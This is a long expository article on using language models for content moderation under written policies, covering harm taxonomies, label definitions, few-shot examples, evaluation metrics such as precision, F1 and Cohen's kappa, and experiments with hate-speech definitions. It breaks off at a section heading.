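# Safety taxonomies and label definitions for content moderation with language models: effects of definitions and few-shot examples on accuracy

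## How a language model applies a written content policy

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a set of rules and acting on whatever breaks them. It now also covers what users ask chatbots and what the chatbots reply. The first automated tools searched for banned words or matched files against a list of known ones. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-as-Prompt* that minor alterations were enough to defeat these tools. Platforms then turned to classifiers, programs that learn to sort content from examples people have labelled. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, follow instructions in ordinary prose, so a platform can put its rules into the prompt (the text a model receives before it answers) and have the model name the rule that a post breaks.

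Moderating content with a prompted model shifts much of the work from collecting examples to writing the policy. The policy's harm categories, definitions, label names and choice of examples can all change which posts the model flags.

### One post from start to finish

Suppose someone posts this on a web forum: "Your parcel is stuck at customs. Log in here with your bank details to release it." The forum runs gpt-oss-safeguard, a model OpenAI released in October 2025 for classifying content under rules the operator supplies. The forum's rules are the sample spam policy from OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

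The forum's software puts the whole policy in the system message, the part of a chat model's input reserved for the operator's standing instructions, and sends the post as the user message.

From here on, "policy" means the full written guidance: labels, definitions, reasons, rules and exceptions. The forum's policy has four categories: allowed content, likely spam, high-risk spam and malicious spam. These categories and the relations between them (here a scale of severity) make up the taxonomy. Each category has a label name, which is the word or code that the model outputs, and a definition, which determines what belongs under the label and what does not. The label name for malicious spam is SP4, and its definition is "Spam with fraud, deception, or harmful intent." Sample messages with their codes follow the definition, including a fake notice of a locked account that asks for a password.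 A labelled sample placed in the prompt to guide the model is a few-shot example. If the forum deleted all the samples and kept only the instructions, the model would be classifying zero-shot.

To answer, gpt-oss-safeguard first writes out its reasoning, which the forum can log and audit, and then gives a verdict in the format the policy prescribes. The guide offers a bare 0 or 1, a short record with a category code, or a longer record with a rationale and the numbers of the rules applied. For the customs post, the correct verdict under the sample policy is SP4, which comes with an instruction to escalate.

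*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) puts the same process in symbols. The prompt *q* is the instruction *I*, the policy *P* and the content *C* joined end to end, and the model assigns a probability to each of the *K* possible labels:

*q* = [*I*; *P*; *C*]

p_θ(*y* = *y_i* | *q*), for *i* = 1, …, *K*

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The policy *P* is part of *q*, so an operator who rewrites *P* changes the probabilities but not the weights.

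Software has to extract a label from the model's reply, which takes some work because models format their answers differently. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes a yes-or-no test built on the one-line definition of "rude" from the social network Bluesky. Some models answered "yes", some answered "Response: yes", and some added line breaks or repeated part of the prompt, so the researchers needed a table of which strings counted as which label. They also had to count replies that exceeded the length limit and posts that triggered the model providers' own content filters. A team using a model in production has to decide how to handle posts that get no usable label.

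After the model labels a post, a person or a rule still has to decide what to do with it. *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), gives example rules under which moderators delete a bullying video if the caption promotes the bullying, but allow a video containing hate speech if the caption condemns the speech. A nude photograph of a minor calls for both deletion and escalation to investigators. OpenAI lists review queues, downranking and filtering as uses for the model's output, and advises against calling the model on every event. A small, fast classifier can first pick out the posts worth a closer look. In the customs case, the forum would probably delete the post and refer the account to a human investigator.

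### Learned policies and written ones

Unlike a language model given a written policy, a traditional classifier learns from labeled examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. People label thousands of items as safe or unsafe under a policy, and training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match their labels. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and instead infers it from what the unsafe items have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

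*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) presents a pair of Polish-language classifiers that show why a trained classifier's rules are hard to change. The team recruited over 1,500 volunteers, who gave more than 60,000 ratings to 6,885 texts. The network has five outputs, one each for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The team deliberately left out disinformation. An operator who wanted to add it would have to gather labelled examples, add a sixth output and retrain the network. Narrowing the meaning of "hate" would be no easier, because somebody would have to revise the volunteers' ratings, which reflect the old meaning. Palla and colleagues observe that platforms often find it impractical to relabel old data after changing their guidelines.

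An operator can change a written policy by editing its text, without retraining the model, because the model's training was not specific to one policy. OpenAI trained the internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching expert judgements on policy-labelling tasks, so it learned how to reach a verdict from a policy. Policies can also be shared as documents. In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of policies for protecting teenagers, which its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes as formatted for use as prompts.

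Bielik Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are guard models, which are language models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, often by category. gpt-oss-safeguard is also policy-adaptive, meaning it was trained to apply whatever policy the prompt contains. The distinction between fixed and adaptive models is not always clear. For example, OpenAI's guide lists Meta's Llama Guard among "prebaked" models with fixed taxonomies, while Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe it as taking a taxonomy as input. General-purpose chat models, which have no special training for moderation, can also take a policy in the prompt.

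Written policies also have drawbacks. In a large training set, if some annotators misread a guideline, thousands of other labels dilute the mistake. Palla and colleagues point out that a prompt lacks this redundancy, so it must spell out every nuance, and that switching from paragraphs to bullet points can change the output. *Case as Judge* (2026) likewise warns that small changes in a policy's wording or layout can alter decisions on the same posts. Neumann and colleagues add that the operator's policy is only one of several layers of instructions, that the model developer's instructions take priority, and that a prompt alone does not guarantee how the model will behave. Even a quick edit therefore needs proper testing before anyone relies on it.

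OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy, and they are faster and cheaper to run. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing.

### Counting the errors

Testing either kind of system requires reference labels, which are usually set by people and used to score a model's answers. For the benchmark of Bluesky posts in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), two authors labeled each post independently and a third settled disagreements.

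If "unsafe" is the positive class, every post falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an unsafe post that the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is an unsafe post that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a safe post that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a safe post that it leaves alone. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* describes the two errors by their victims: false positives restrict users who broke no rule, and false negatives leave users exposed to content that did. The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

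- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged posts that really are unsafe.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe posts that the model flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe posts that the model flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- Macro-F1 = the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes. With two classes it is ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)].

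F1 is a harmonic mean, so a model cannot make up for very low precision with very high recall. Macro-F1 gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) found that the name "macro-F1" is also used for a second measure, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two measures can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz examined 42 papers on shared classification tasks, and fewer than a quarter gave a formula.

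In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 270 are unsafe. Filters A and B each catch 67% of the unsafe posts, but A wrongly flags 1.5% of the safe posts and B wrongly flags 5%. A third filter flags nothing.

| | Filter A | Filter B | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe posts flagged (TP) | 181 | 181 | 0 |
| Unsafe posts missed (FN) | 89 | 89 | 270 |
| Safe posts flagged (FP) | 146 | 487 | 0 |
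| Safe posts left alone (TN) | 9,584 | 9,243 | 9,730 |
| Precision | 0.55 | 0.27 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy (share of all labels correct) | 97.65% | 94.24% | 97.30% |

A 5% error rate on safe posts sounds tolerable, yet nearly three out of four of filter B's flags are wrong. There are 36 safe posts for every unsafe one, so a small fraction of the safe pile outnumbers most of the unsafe pile. By accuracy, filter B is worse than doing nothing. The inputs are realistic: Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts unsafe, and Google's Gemini 3.5 reached a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67 on them. (With only 27 unsafe posts, a single extra hit or miss moves recall by almost four points.)

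The dependence on how common harm is, its prevalence, can be written in one line. The flag rate is the share of all posts that a model flags, and

precision = recall × prevalence / flag rate.

For filter A, precision is 0.67 × 0.027 / 0.0327, or 0.55. Opitz recommends this formula for estimating precision on a new stream of content. Recall carries over to the new stream if its unsafe posts are much like the old ones, and the flag rate comes from running the model. Precision does not carry over, because it depends on the share of posts that are unsafe. If half of the 10,000 posts had been unsafe, filter B would have scored a precision of 0.93 with no change in its behaviour. F1 and macro-F1 have the same problem, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out. This is a reason for care with headline figures such as the F1 of 82.9% on one public test set in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview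 of gpt-oss-safeguard*.

Wróbel and colleagues ran several guard models on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users. The smaller Bielik Guard had a precision of 77.65%, against 31.55% for a Polish rival and 11.36% for Qwen3Guard, a small multilingual model. The reported false positive rates were 0.63%, 4.70% and 17.17%, or about 19, 141 and 515 prompts. Each model correctly flagged about 65 or 66 prompts, so the difference in precision came almost entirely from false alarms. Annotators judged each model by its own taxonomy, so the models may not have correctly flagged the same prompts. They also labelled only prompts that at least one model had flagged, which leaves recall unknown and makes the "false positive rates" shares of all 3,000 prompts.

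Other test sets are at the opposite extreme and contain mostly harmful content. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) uses a Polish benchmark in which 97% of the items count as crime. A program that labels every item "crime" and nothing else scores 0.910 on micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all categories before calculating the score.

Even on a test set with equal parts harmful and benign material, accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a model tends to make. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested small open models on such a set. Llama-3.1-8B (accuracy 0.54) flagged 85% of the benign items, which would overwhelm a review team. OLMo-2-7B (accuracy 0.68) missed 54% of the harmful ones.

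The choice of sample also determines which errors a test can detect. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that people agreed with 83.7% of the flags in a sample of posts that Bluesky's own system had labelled. That sample could not include posts the system had missed, so the researchers also drew 1,000 posts at random from the whole stream, where the system's recall was 0.222.

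### When two annotators agree

Overall agreement between human annotators is also misleading when harmful posts are rare. Suppose two annotators label 10,000 posts, each flags 270 (2.7%), and they agree on 97% of the posts. They differ on 300 posts, so they share only 120 flags. When one annotator calls a post unsafe, the other agrees less than half the time. The 97% agreement comes almost entirely from harmless posts that neither flagged.

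Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both annotators flagged posts at random but kept their flag rates. Here p_e = 0.027² + 0.973² ≈ 0.947, so kappa is (0.970 − 0.947) / (1 − 0.947), or about 0.43. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

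Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it can be low when nearly all cases fall into one category, even if the raters hardly ever disagree. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses this as a paradox. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, with 52 joint "yes" ratings and one joint "no", and kappa was 0.18. Rebalancing the joint ratings to 27 and 26, with the same number of disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77. Kappas from samples with different shares of harmful content are therefore not directly comparable. Majumdar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.813 for a collection in which about 30% of the posts were unsafe, and the same annotators might well score lower on random traffic.

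### Two meanings of "calibration"

Researchers use "calibration" for two different adjustments. One is few-shot calibration, which means putting labelled examples in the prompt to move a model's judgements towards the intended boundary. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses the term this way for a model that grades other models' answers. Adding one example of a bad answer raised the grader's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%, but the gain almost disappeared when the researchers combined eight gradings per answer.

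Probability calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to each of a thousand labels, about 900 of them should be correct. Hu found all six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag* overconfident. Rescaling each model's confidence with a single fitted number, called a temperature, cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any labels. A model can also be well calibrated relative to others and still moderate poorly. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking but missed more than half of the harmful items.

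The term "few-shot" doesn't always refer to examples in the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes "few-shot recalibration", which uses about 50 labelled items to fit a correction to the model's confidence and puts none of them in the prompt.

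## Dividing harmful content into categories

A taxonomy determines which harms a model can label and where one harm ends and the next begins. Some published taxonomies have six categories and others have more than a hundred, and two of similar size can divide the same posts quite differently.

### What a category describes

A category can describe a post's topic, the speaker's intent, the act the post performs, the person or group it targets, or the harm that may follow. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, set out the taxonomy of the gaming platform Roblox, which includes the topic categories "Political Figures and Entities" and "Religious Content". A model can apply a topic category just by recognising the subject, but it will then flag harmless mentions along with harmful ones. This suits a platform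 that wants no politics at all, but produces false positives for one that only wants to stop political abuse. To counter this kind of error, the guard model described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is trained partly on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic, vocabulary or form and differ only in intent.

Intent is harder to apply because the model has to infer it from the text. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 34,248 samples of exchanges between people and language models, with a category for "Criminal Planning/Confessions". Under its instructions, annotators consider what the speaker intends and can choose a "Needs Caution" label when there is too little context to judge. A model that classifies by intent will tend to miss requests whose purpose the user has disguised.

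*Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a small policy-adaptive guard model, bases its test taxonomy on acts. The training data had a broad "Privacy Violation" category, while the test taxonomy has "Doxxing" and "Identity Theft". The test taxonomy separates categories by type of harm, never by severity. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, groups its hazards partly by consequence. It defines a physical hazard as a chatbot response that endorses or enables behaviour causing physical harm. The label still describes the response, and MLCommons did not develop the taxonomy to estimate how likely real harm is.

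Most taxonomies mix these principles, which causes much of the overlap between categories. For example, one prompt in AEGIS2.0 asks how to ship a bomb to a friend without getting caught. Its labels, "Guns/Illegal Weapons" (a topic) and "Criminal Planning/Confessions" (an act), are both correct.

Dividing content by a single principle reduces overlap between categories but doesn't eliminate it. Shieldstral's test taxonomy requires sibling categories to be disjoint, so that each text belongs to exactly one. But a sample pair in the paper treats physical violence and kidnapping as siblings. The paper gives "no" as the correct answer to whether a text about a kidnapping describes "any form of deliberate physical harm", though many readers would say yes.

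### Gaps, leftovers and second labels

A model can miss a harm when its taxonomy has no category for it. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a policy-adaptive guard model from Ant Group, states that the model may label a risk safe if no active rule covers it. An operator should want this from a model that follows the written policy, but it means that a better model cannot fix an incomplete taxonomy. A test set built from the same taxonomy won't reveal the gap, since it contains no examples of the missing harm.

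A guard model may get little training on a harm even when its taxonomy has a category for it. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models on categories drawn from platforms' official policies and found large differences in performance between categories, with precision well above recall across domains. Gaps in coverage could explain the low recall, but so could weak detection of harms the models do cover.

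A residual category such as "Other" lets annotators label harms that no other category covers. In AEGIS2.0, annotators who chose "Other" picked from a list of further risks or described the hazard in their own words, and the team later sorted these answers into nine additional categories, including malware, fraud and manipulation. Without that option, an annotator facing a phishing kit would have had to call it safe or force it into a category that didn't fit. But a moderator learns almost nothing about a harm from the label "Other", and Ghosh and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually needs to give the user a reason when it blocks a request. Harmless posts that look odd may also end up in a loosely defined "Other", since nothing in its name excludes them.

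The designer also has to decide how many labels one item can have. SingGuard returns a single triggered category. If a threat includes the victim's home address, labeling it only as a threat hides the privacy violation from the people who handle such violations. Allowing several labels can lead annotators or models to tag everything faintly relevant. AEGIS2.0 calls for the minimum set of categories that fits, with no fixed limit.

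Language models write labels one after another, which complicates multi-label classification. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* that models tend to suppress all but one label at each step. A post might be both hateful and threatening, but while the model is writing "hate", the probability of "threat" can be close to zero. That probability can therefore badly understate the chance that the post is a threat. Shieldstral avoids the problem by answering a separate yes-or-no question for each category, each with its own score. The test taxonomy has 90 categories across its three levels, so a full check of one post would take 90 questions.

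### How finely to divide

Many taxonomies are trees, with broad categories divided into narrower ones. In *Opir* (2026), "toxicity" contains "harassment and abuse", which in turn contains "personal insults", "bullying" and five other categories. This structure makes some errors less serious, because a model that picks the wrong narrow category may still have the right parent. Narrow categories also let a platform treat a personal insult differently from a sustained campaign. But each new boundary creates another opportunity for error, and rare categories are hard to test.

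Dividing harmful content into many categories can leave some with very few test examples. Roblox's published test set, RobloxGuard-Eval, has 2,872 examples, of which 1,980 violate nothing. The rest cover 22 of the taxonomy's 25 categories, and seven of those have five examples or fewer. The intellectual property category has only one, so a model's recall there is either 0% or 100%.

HaloGuard argues for narrow categories when a model writes the training data. It reasons that a model asked for examples of a broad harm keeps producing the same few typical cases, while narrow subcategories force it to cover the less typical ones too. A narrow category also makes it possible to write a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt. These arguments concern generating training data, so they don't show that a model reading categories in its prompt benefits from having more of them.

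Dividing some harms more finely than others distorts average scores. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of moderation systems, uses its own 11 categories partly because some existing taxonomies had several categories for cyber attacks but only one for assault, drug offences and harassment together. With such a taxonomy, an average over categories, such as macro-F1, gives cyber attacks several times as much weight as the other three harms combined.

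### Published taxonomies side by side

Meta's Llama Guard began with six categories and later adopted a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) gives the descriptions of the first 12 as used in one version, Llama Guard 3 Vision. They draw heavily on criminal law, with separate categories for violent, non-violent and sex-related crimes. "Non-Violent Crimes" includes financial, drug, weapons and cyber offences. The emphasis on law dates back to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), where one criterion for including a hazard was that it be widely recognized internationally as an illegal activity.

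The default categories of Alibaba's guard model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) come from *S-Eval* (2024), a safety benchmark, and divide crime much more finely. Drugs, weapons, property crime and economic crime each have their own category, as do hacking and malicious code.

| Taxonomy | Size | How it divides harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, first scheme | 6 categories | Meta's own early scheme |
| Llama Guard, later list | 13 hazards | Largely by type of crime, with hate, privacy, self-harm and others |
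| *AILuminate* | 12 hazards in 3 groups | Physical, non-physical and context-dependent |
| *YuFeng-XGuard*, from S-Eval | 9 dimensions, 28 categories | By field: crime, health, privacy, extremism, minors and so on |
| *SingGuard* | 8 dimensions, 27 categories, over 80 risk types | By field, including agent safety and animal abuse |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 12 core and 9 finer categories, plus "Other" | A mixture of topics, acts and targets |
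| Nandwana and colleagues | 25 categories, 22 of them in the test set | By platform rule, including advertising and payments |
| *Shieldstral*, test taxonomy | 12 top categories, 26 below them, 52 leaves | By type of act |

The category counts can be misleading. YuFeng-XGuard's developers describe S-Eval as a four-level system with 9 dimensions and 28 categories, while the S-Eval paper reports 8 dimensions and 102 risks. One of SingGuard's eight dimensions is benign content, which leaves seven kinds of harm. The 23 categories sometimes quoted for RobloxGuard-Eval include "None". Only seven of the 13 hazards in MLCommons's version 0.5 had test items.

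### A slur aimed at a named user

A forum reply that directs an ethnic slur at a named user is hate because it attacks a person for belonging to a group, and it is also harassment because it attacks one identifiable person.

Which category it belongs in depends on the taxonomy. Roblox has one category for slurs and hate speech and another for bullying and harassment, so both fit. Both also fit in AEGIS2.0, which separates harassment from hate so that customers can moderate each on its own. The 12 descriptions for Llama Guard 3 Vision mention harassment only under sex-related crimes, so only "Hate" fits. In YuFeng-XGuard, "Hate Speech" is the parent of both "Abusive Curses" and "Cyberbullying", so the parent category is clear but the subcategory is not.

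A precedence rule decides in advance which label applies when a post fits two categories. A forum might write: "If a post attacks someone for a protected characteristic, label it hate, even if it names a user." A hypothetical test set of 1,000 posts contains 100 slurs aimed at nobody in particular, 100 cases of bullying without slurs, 100 slurs aimed at named users, and 700 safe posts. The annotators followed the rule, so the reference labels are 200 hate and 100 harassment. The forum runs the model twice, first without the rule in its prompt and then with it.

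| Reference label | No rule: hate | No rule: harassment | No rule: safe | Rule: hate | Rule: harassment | Rule: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate (200) | 125 | 55 | 20 | 175 | 5 | 20 |
| Harassment (100) | 5 | 85 | 10 | 5 | 85 | 10 |
| Safe (700) | 10 | 10 | 680 | 10 | 10 | 680 |

The rule moves 50 posts from the harassment column to the hate column, which raises category accuracy on the 300 unsafe posts from 70% to 87%. The safe/unsafe score doesn't change, because both labels count as unsafe. With or without the rule, the model flags 270 of the 300 unsafe posts and 20 of the 700 safe ones, for an F1 of 0.92. In practice, any edit to a prompt might also change a few safe/unsafe verdicts. The rule would shrink the harassment team's queue from 150 posts to 100, with the same 85 belonging there in both cases.

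If the annotators also had no rule and chose between the two labels at random, no model could be expected to match them on more than half of the named-user slurs. Even a model that labeled everything else correctly could reach only about 83% category accuracy, and the remaining errors would appear to be the model's.

A precedence rule also has a drawback. If a forum's harassment team contacts victims, but the rule labels posts that are both hate and harassment only as hate, nobody contacts the victims of those posts. Such a forum would do better to allow both labels.

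Measured scores also show a gap between detecting harm and naming its category. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scored guard models on both tasks. On HEx-PHI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b got the safe/unsafe verdict right 96.5% of the time and the category 51.0% of the time. The best category score of any model was 58.3%. Every request in HEx-PHI is harmful, so the safe/unsafe score doesn't measure false positives. A low category score can also result from a fixed output format rather than confusion between similar categories. Across four other datasets, Llama Guard 3 scored 78.6% on safety and 1.8% on category. Li, Zeng and colleagues read its answers and found that it could only reply in its own format, whatever categories they supplied.

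The scoring method can also hide category errors. Ghosh and colleagues report category accuracy as high as 94%, but they grouped related categories into broader themes and accepted any answer within the right theme. If hate and harassment shared a theme, labeling one as the other would count as correct.

### What experiments have measured

Very few experiments change only the taxonomy. The closest is by Ghosh and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same samples with the same safe/unsafe labels but with two different category lists in the prompt. The short list had the 12 core categories and put everything else under "Other", while the long list added the nine finer ones. Average F1 on safe/unsafe verdicts was 0.787 with the short list and 0.803 with the long one. They attribute the gain to risks such as phishing and malware, which appear in one of the test sets but not among the core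 categories.

The longer list's advantage is fragile. Most of the gain came from one of the four tests, where F1 rose from 0.789 to 0.847 but scores also varied most between training runs. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the longer list scored lower than the short one, 0.759 against 0.789. When the training data also included examples of chatbots refusing harmful requests, the short list scored slightly higher on average, 0.813 against 0.808. These models were trained on the lists, and a model given a list only in its prompt may behave differently.

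The evidence on rule order is better. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) gave four models the same rules in their original order, reversed and randomly shuffled. The share of posts on which a model's verdict stayed the same ranged from 65.7% for GuardReasoner-3B to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B with reasoning on. DynaGuard-8B, a policy-adaptive guard model, fell from 81.7% accuracy in the original order to an average of 74.2% in the altered orders. GuardReasoner-3B rose from 60.7% to 67.1%, so the original order was not generally better. Accuracy measured with one order may therefore not hold for another.

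Order also affects a choice between two options. When Hu swapped the letters standing for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless items on one benchmark instead of 26%, but it missed 46% of the harmful items instead of 6%.

Ways of prompting a model with hierarchical labels have been compared only outside moderation. *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes three: asking for the leaf label directly, asking for the whole path, or going down the tree one level at a time, showing only the children of the label just chosen. The third keeps each list of labels short, but a wrong choice near the top of the tree rules out the correct leaf.

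Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for moderation policies. There also seems to be no test that gives one prompted model the same posts under 6, 12 and 50 categories with matched definitions, or one that adds and removes a residual category or a precedence rule. Such a test would need careful design, because a longer list also gives the model more rules to judge at once. For now, advice on how many categories to put in a prompt rests on reasoning and on the small, reversible effect in AEGIS2.0.

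### Shared standards and platform rules

The main argument for a shared taxonomy is that it makes results comparable. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which builds its categories on AILuminate's 12 hazards, argues that verdicts under a home-made scheme are neither comparable across systems nor citable. If one vendor's "harassment" category includes slurs and another's doesn't, their recall figures for harassment measure different tasks. Taxonomies can also disagree about whether content is unsafe at all. When YuFeng-XGuard's developers relabelled public datasets under one taxonomy, some items changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse, and the team dropped inconsistent samples, about 10% of the data.

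The argument for platform-specific taxonomies is that they fit each platform's needs better. Nandwana and colleagues say that no taxonomy suits every product. Dating content, for example, may be fine in an app for adults but inappropriate for under-18s. Roblox also has rules on directing users off the platform and on paid random items, which have no counterpart in the MLCommons list. MLCommons wrote that list for chatbot responses. A forum using it could classify a phishing message under non-violent crimes but would have no category for ordinary spam. Needs also differ within a company. Palla and colleagues describe platform-wide rules that feed into product-specific policies and then into detailed annotation guidelines.

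AILuminate's two contextual hazards, sexual content and specialised advice, can be harmless in some settings, and an operator can leave them out where they don't apply. However, the overall scores of two systems aren't comparable if they leave out different hazards.

A platform can also moderate with its own categories and translate the results into shared codes for reporting. The distillation recipe does this with seven categories that merge the 12 hazards. It describes the translation as losing information, because a verdict for a merged category expands into all the hazards inside it, with no record of which one the model detected. Translation is harder when two taxonomies divide a subject on different principles. Shieldstral's training taxonomy sorts sexual content by explicitness and its test taxonomy sorts it by consent, and no leaf in one matches a leaf in the other. A label recording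 that a text is explicit doesn't show whether it depicts an assault, so someone would have to read the text again to assign the new label.

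## What a definition contains and which errors it changes

A category name such as "hate" is not enough to classify many posts, so the definition has to cover them. Hate speech is a good test case because laws, platforms and researchers define it differently. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions: 13 from research papers, three from social networks, two from official documents, and two generated by ChatGPT and Gemini. They broke these into 14 "conceptual elements" and tested how language models classify posts when the prompt includes only some of them.

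The elements form three layers. The four foundational elements are the form of communication, the target, the problematic content, and the attributes for which the target is attacked. Another four elaborate on these. The remaining six are accessories, namely consequences for society, consequences for individuals, exceptions, implicit hate, examples, and references to law.

### Building a definition clause by clause

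Melis and colleagues gave each element a fixed wording, so that definitions with an element in common use the same words for it. The table shows how the main elements fit together.

| Element | Wording | Effect on what counts as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Form of communication | "any kind of content" | Every post is a candidate |
| Problematic content | "conveys malevolent intentions" | Leaves out friendly and neutral posts |
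| Target | "toward a group or an individual" | Leaves out swearing at objects |
| Addressed attributes | "motivated by inherent characteristics that are attributed to that group" | Leaves out insults unrelated to group membership |
| List of attributes | Ten examples, from race to health conditions, "or other characteristics" | Names typical attributes but keeps the list open |
| Exception | Attacks on "personality traits, ideas, or opinions" are not hate speech | Leaves out personal and political insults explicitly |
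| Implicit hate | "indirect or coded language that uses Irony, Stereotypes, or Misinformation" | Brings in hostility with no slur or threat |

Suppose someone writes that the mayor is the dumbest politician in the country. If a definition of hate speech includes only form, problematic content and target, the post qualifies because it is hostile and aimed at a person. Melis and colleagues treat that short version as a definition of offensive language. Adding the attributes clause excludes the post, since the insult has nothing to do with any group the mayor belongs to. Melis and colleagues avoided the phrase "protected group" because it needs its own definition, which varies with law and culture.

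Most of the elaborations only restate a foundational element at greater length, but one extends the target to anyone who "is thought to be" a member of a group. The definition then covers an attack on a Sikh whom the attacker mistakes for a Muslim.

Deciding which elements a definition contains takes judgement. Two of the 20 definitions, from 2012 and 2021, describe abusive speech targeting group characteristics and give the same four examples, but Melis and colleagues credit only the 2021 one with the attributes element. Only Facebook's definition has an exception, and they credit only Gemini's with covering implicit hate.

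For a reader who applied it perfectly, the finished definition would work like a logical formula:

hate speech = (open or implicit hostility) AND target AND attributes AND NOT exception

Required conditions and exceptions narrow the category, so they should reduce false positives but may increase false negatives. The implicit-hate clause widens the category and should have the opposite effect. Each required condition also gives a model another chance to miss a hateful post. If a model recognised each of three conditions in 90% of hateful posts, and its mistakes were independent, it would recognise all three in only 73% of them (0.9³).

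### Three models, three datasets

Melis and colleagues tested three small instruction-following models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Flan-T5-XL) on three datasets. HateCheck consists of constructed test cases for 29 specific abilities, such as recognising threats or negated hate. Learning from the Worst contains posts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. Measuring Hate Speech contains real comments from social media.

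HateCheck has 3,901 items, 68% hateful, and the team sampled the other two datasets to match its size and share of hateful items. Each model answered 1 or 0 for every item, and the team repeated each experiment three times. They first compared versions of the base definition, then added accessory elements and the attribute list to the version that scored best. They also tried each dataset's own definition and a prompt with no definition. The scores below are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

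| Dataset | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best base version | Best with added elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama-3-8B | 84.82 | 76.72 | 80.14 | 79.72 |
| HateCheck | Mistral-7B | 78.57 | 75.10 | 78.20 | 81.69 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5-XL | 72.18 | 75.95 | 76.29 | 75.95 |
| Learning from the Worst | Llama-3-8B | 72.07 | 73.86 | 73.42 | 74.24 |
| Learning from the Worst | Mistral-7B | 56.05 | 53.83 | 55.82 | 62.17 |
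| Learning from the Worst | Flan-T5-XL | 60.99 | 62.43 | 64.19 | 63.84 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama-3-8B | 75.94 | 74.17 | 73.99 | 74.67 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral-7B | 79.12 | 77.10 | 77.14 | 78.22 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Flan-T5-XL | 74.21 | 74.79 | 75.54 | 75.30 |

Llama-3 did best with no definition on two of the three datasets. Mistral's score rose only when the definition included extra elements, and on the real comments it stayed below its score with no definition. Flan-T5 scored higher with every definition than with none. The dataset's own definition was not the best choice in any of the nine pairings of model and dataset, although the annotators' labels were supposed to reflect it.

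Some of these differences are too small to trust. Flan-T5 gave the same answer in all three runs for only about three quarters of the HateCheck items, so its gain of about one point on the real comments could be noise. The team also picked the best of 17 crafted definitions using the same items they scored it on, so its score will be somewhat higher than it would be on new posts.

Longer definitions were not reliably better either. In the first round of definitions, the correlation between length and HateCheck score was −0.96 for Mistral, close to zero for Llama-3 and +0.62 for Flan-T5.

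### Which errors a clause moves

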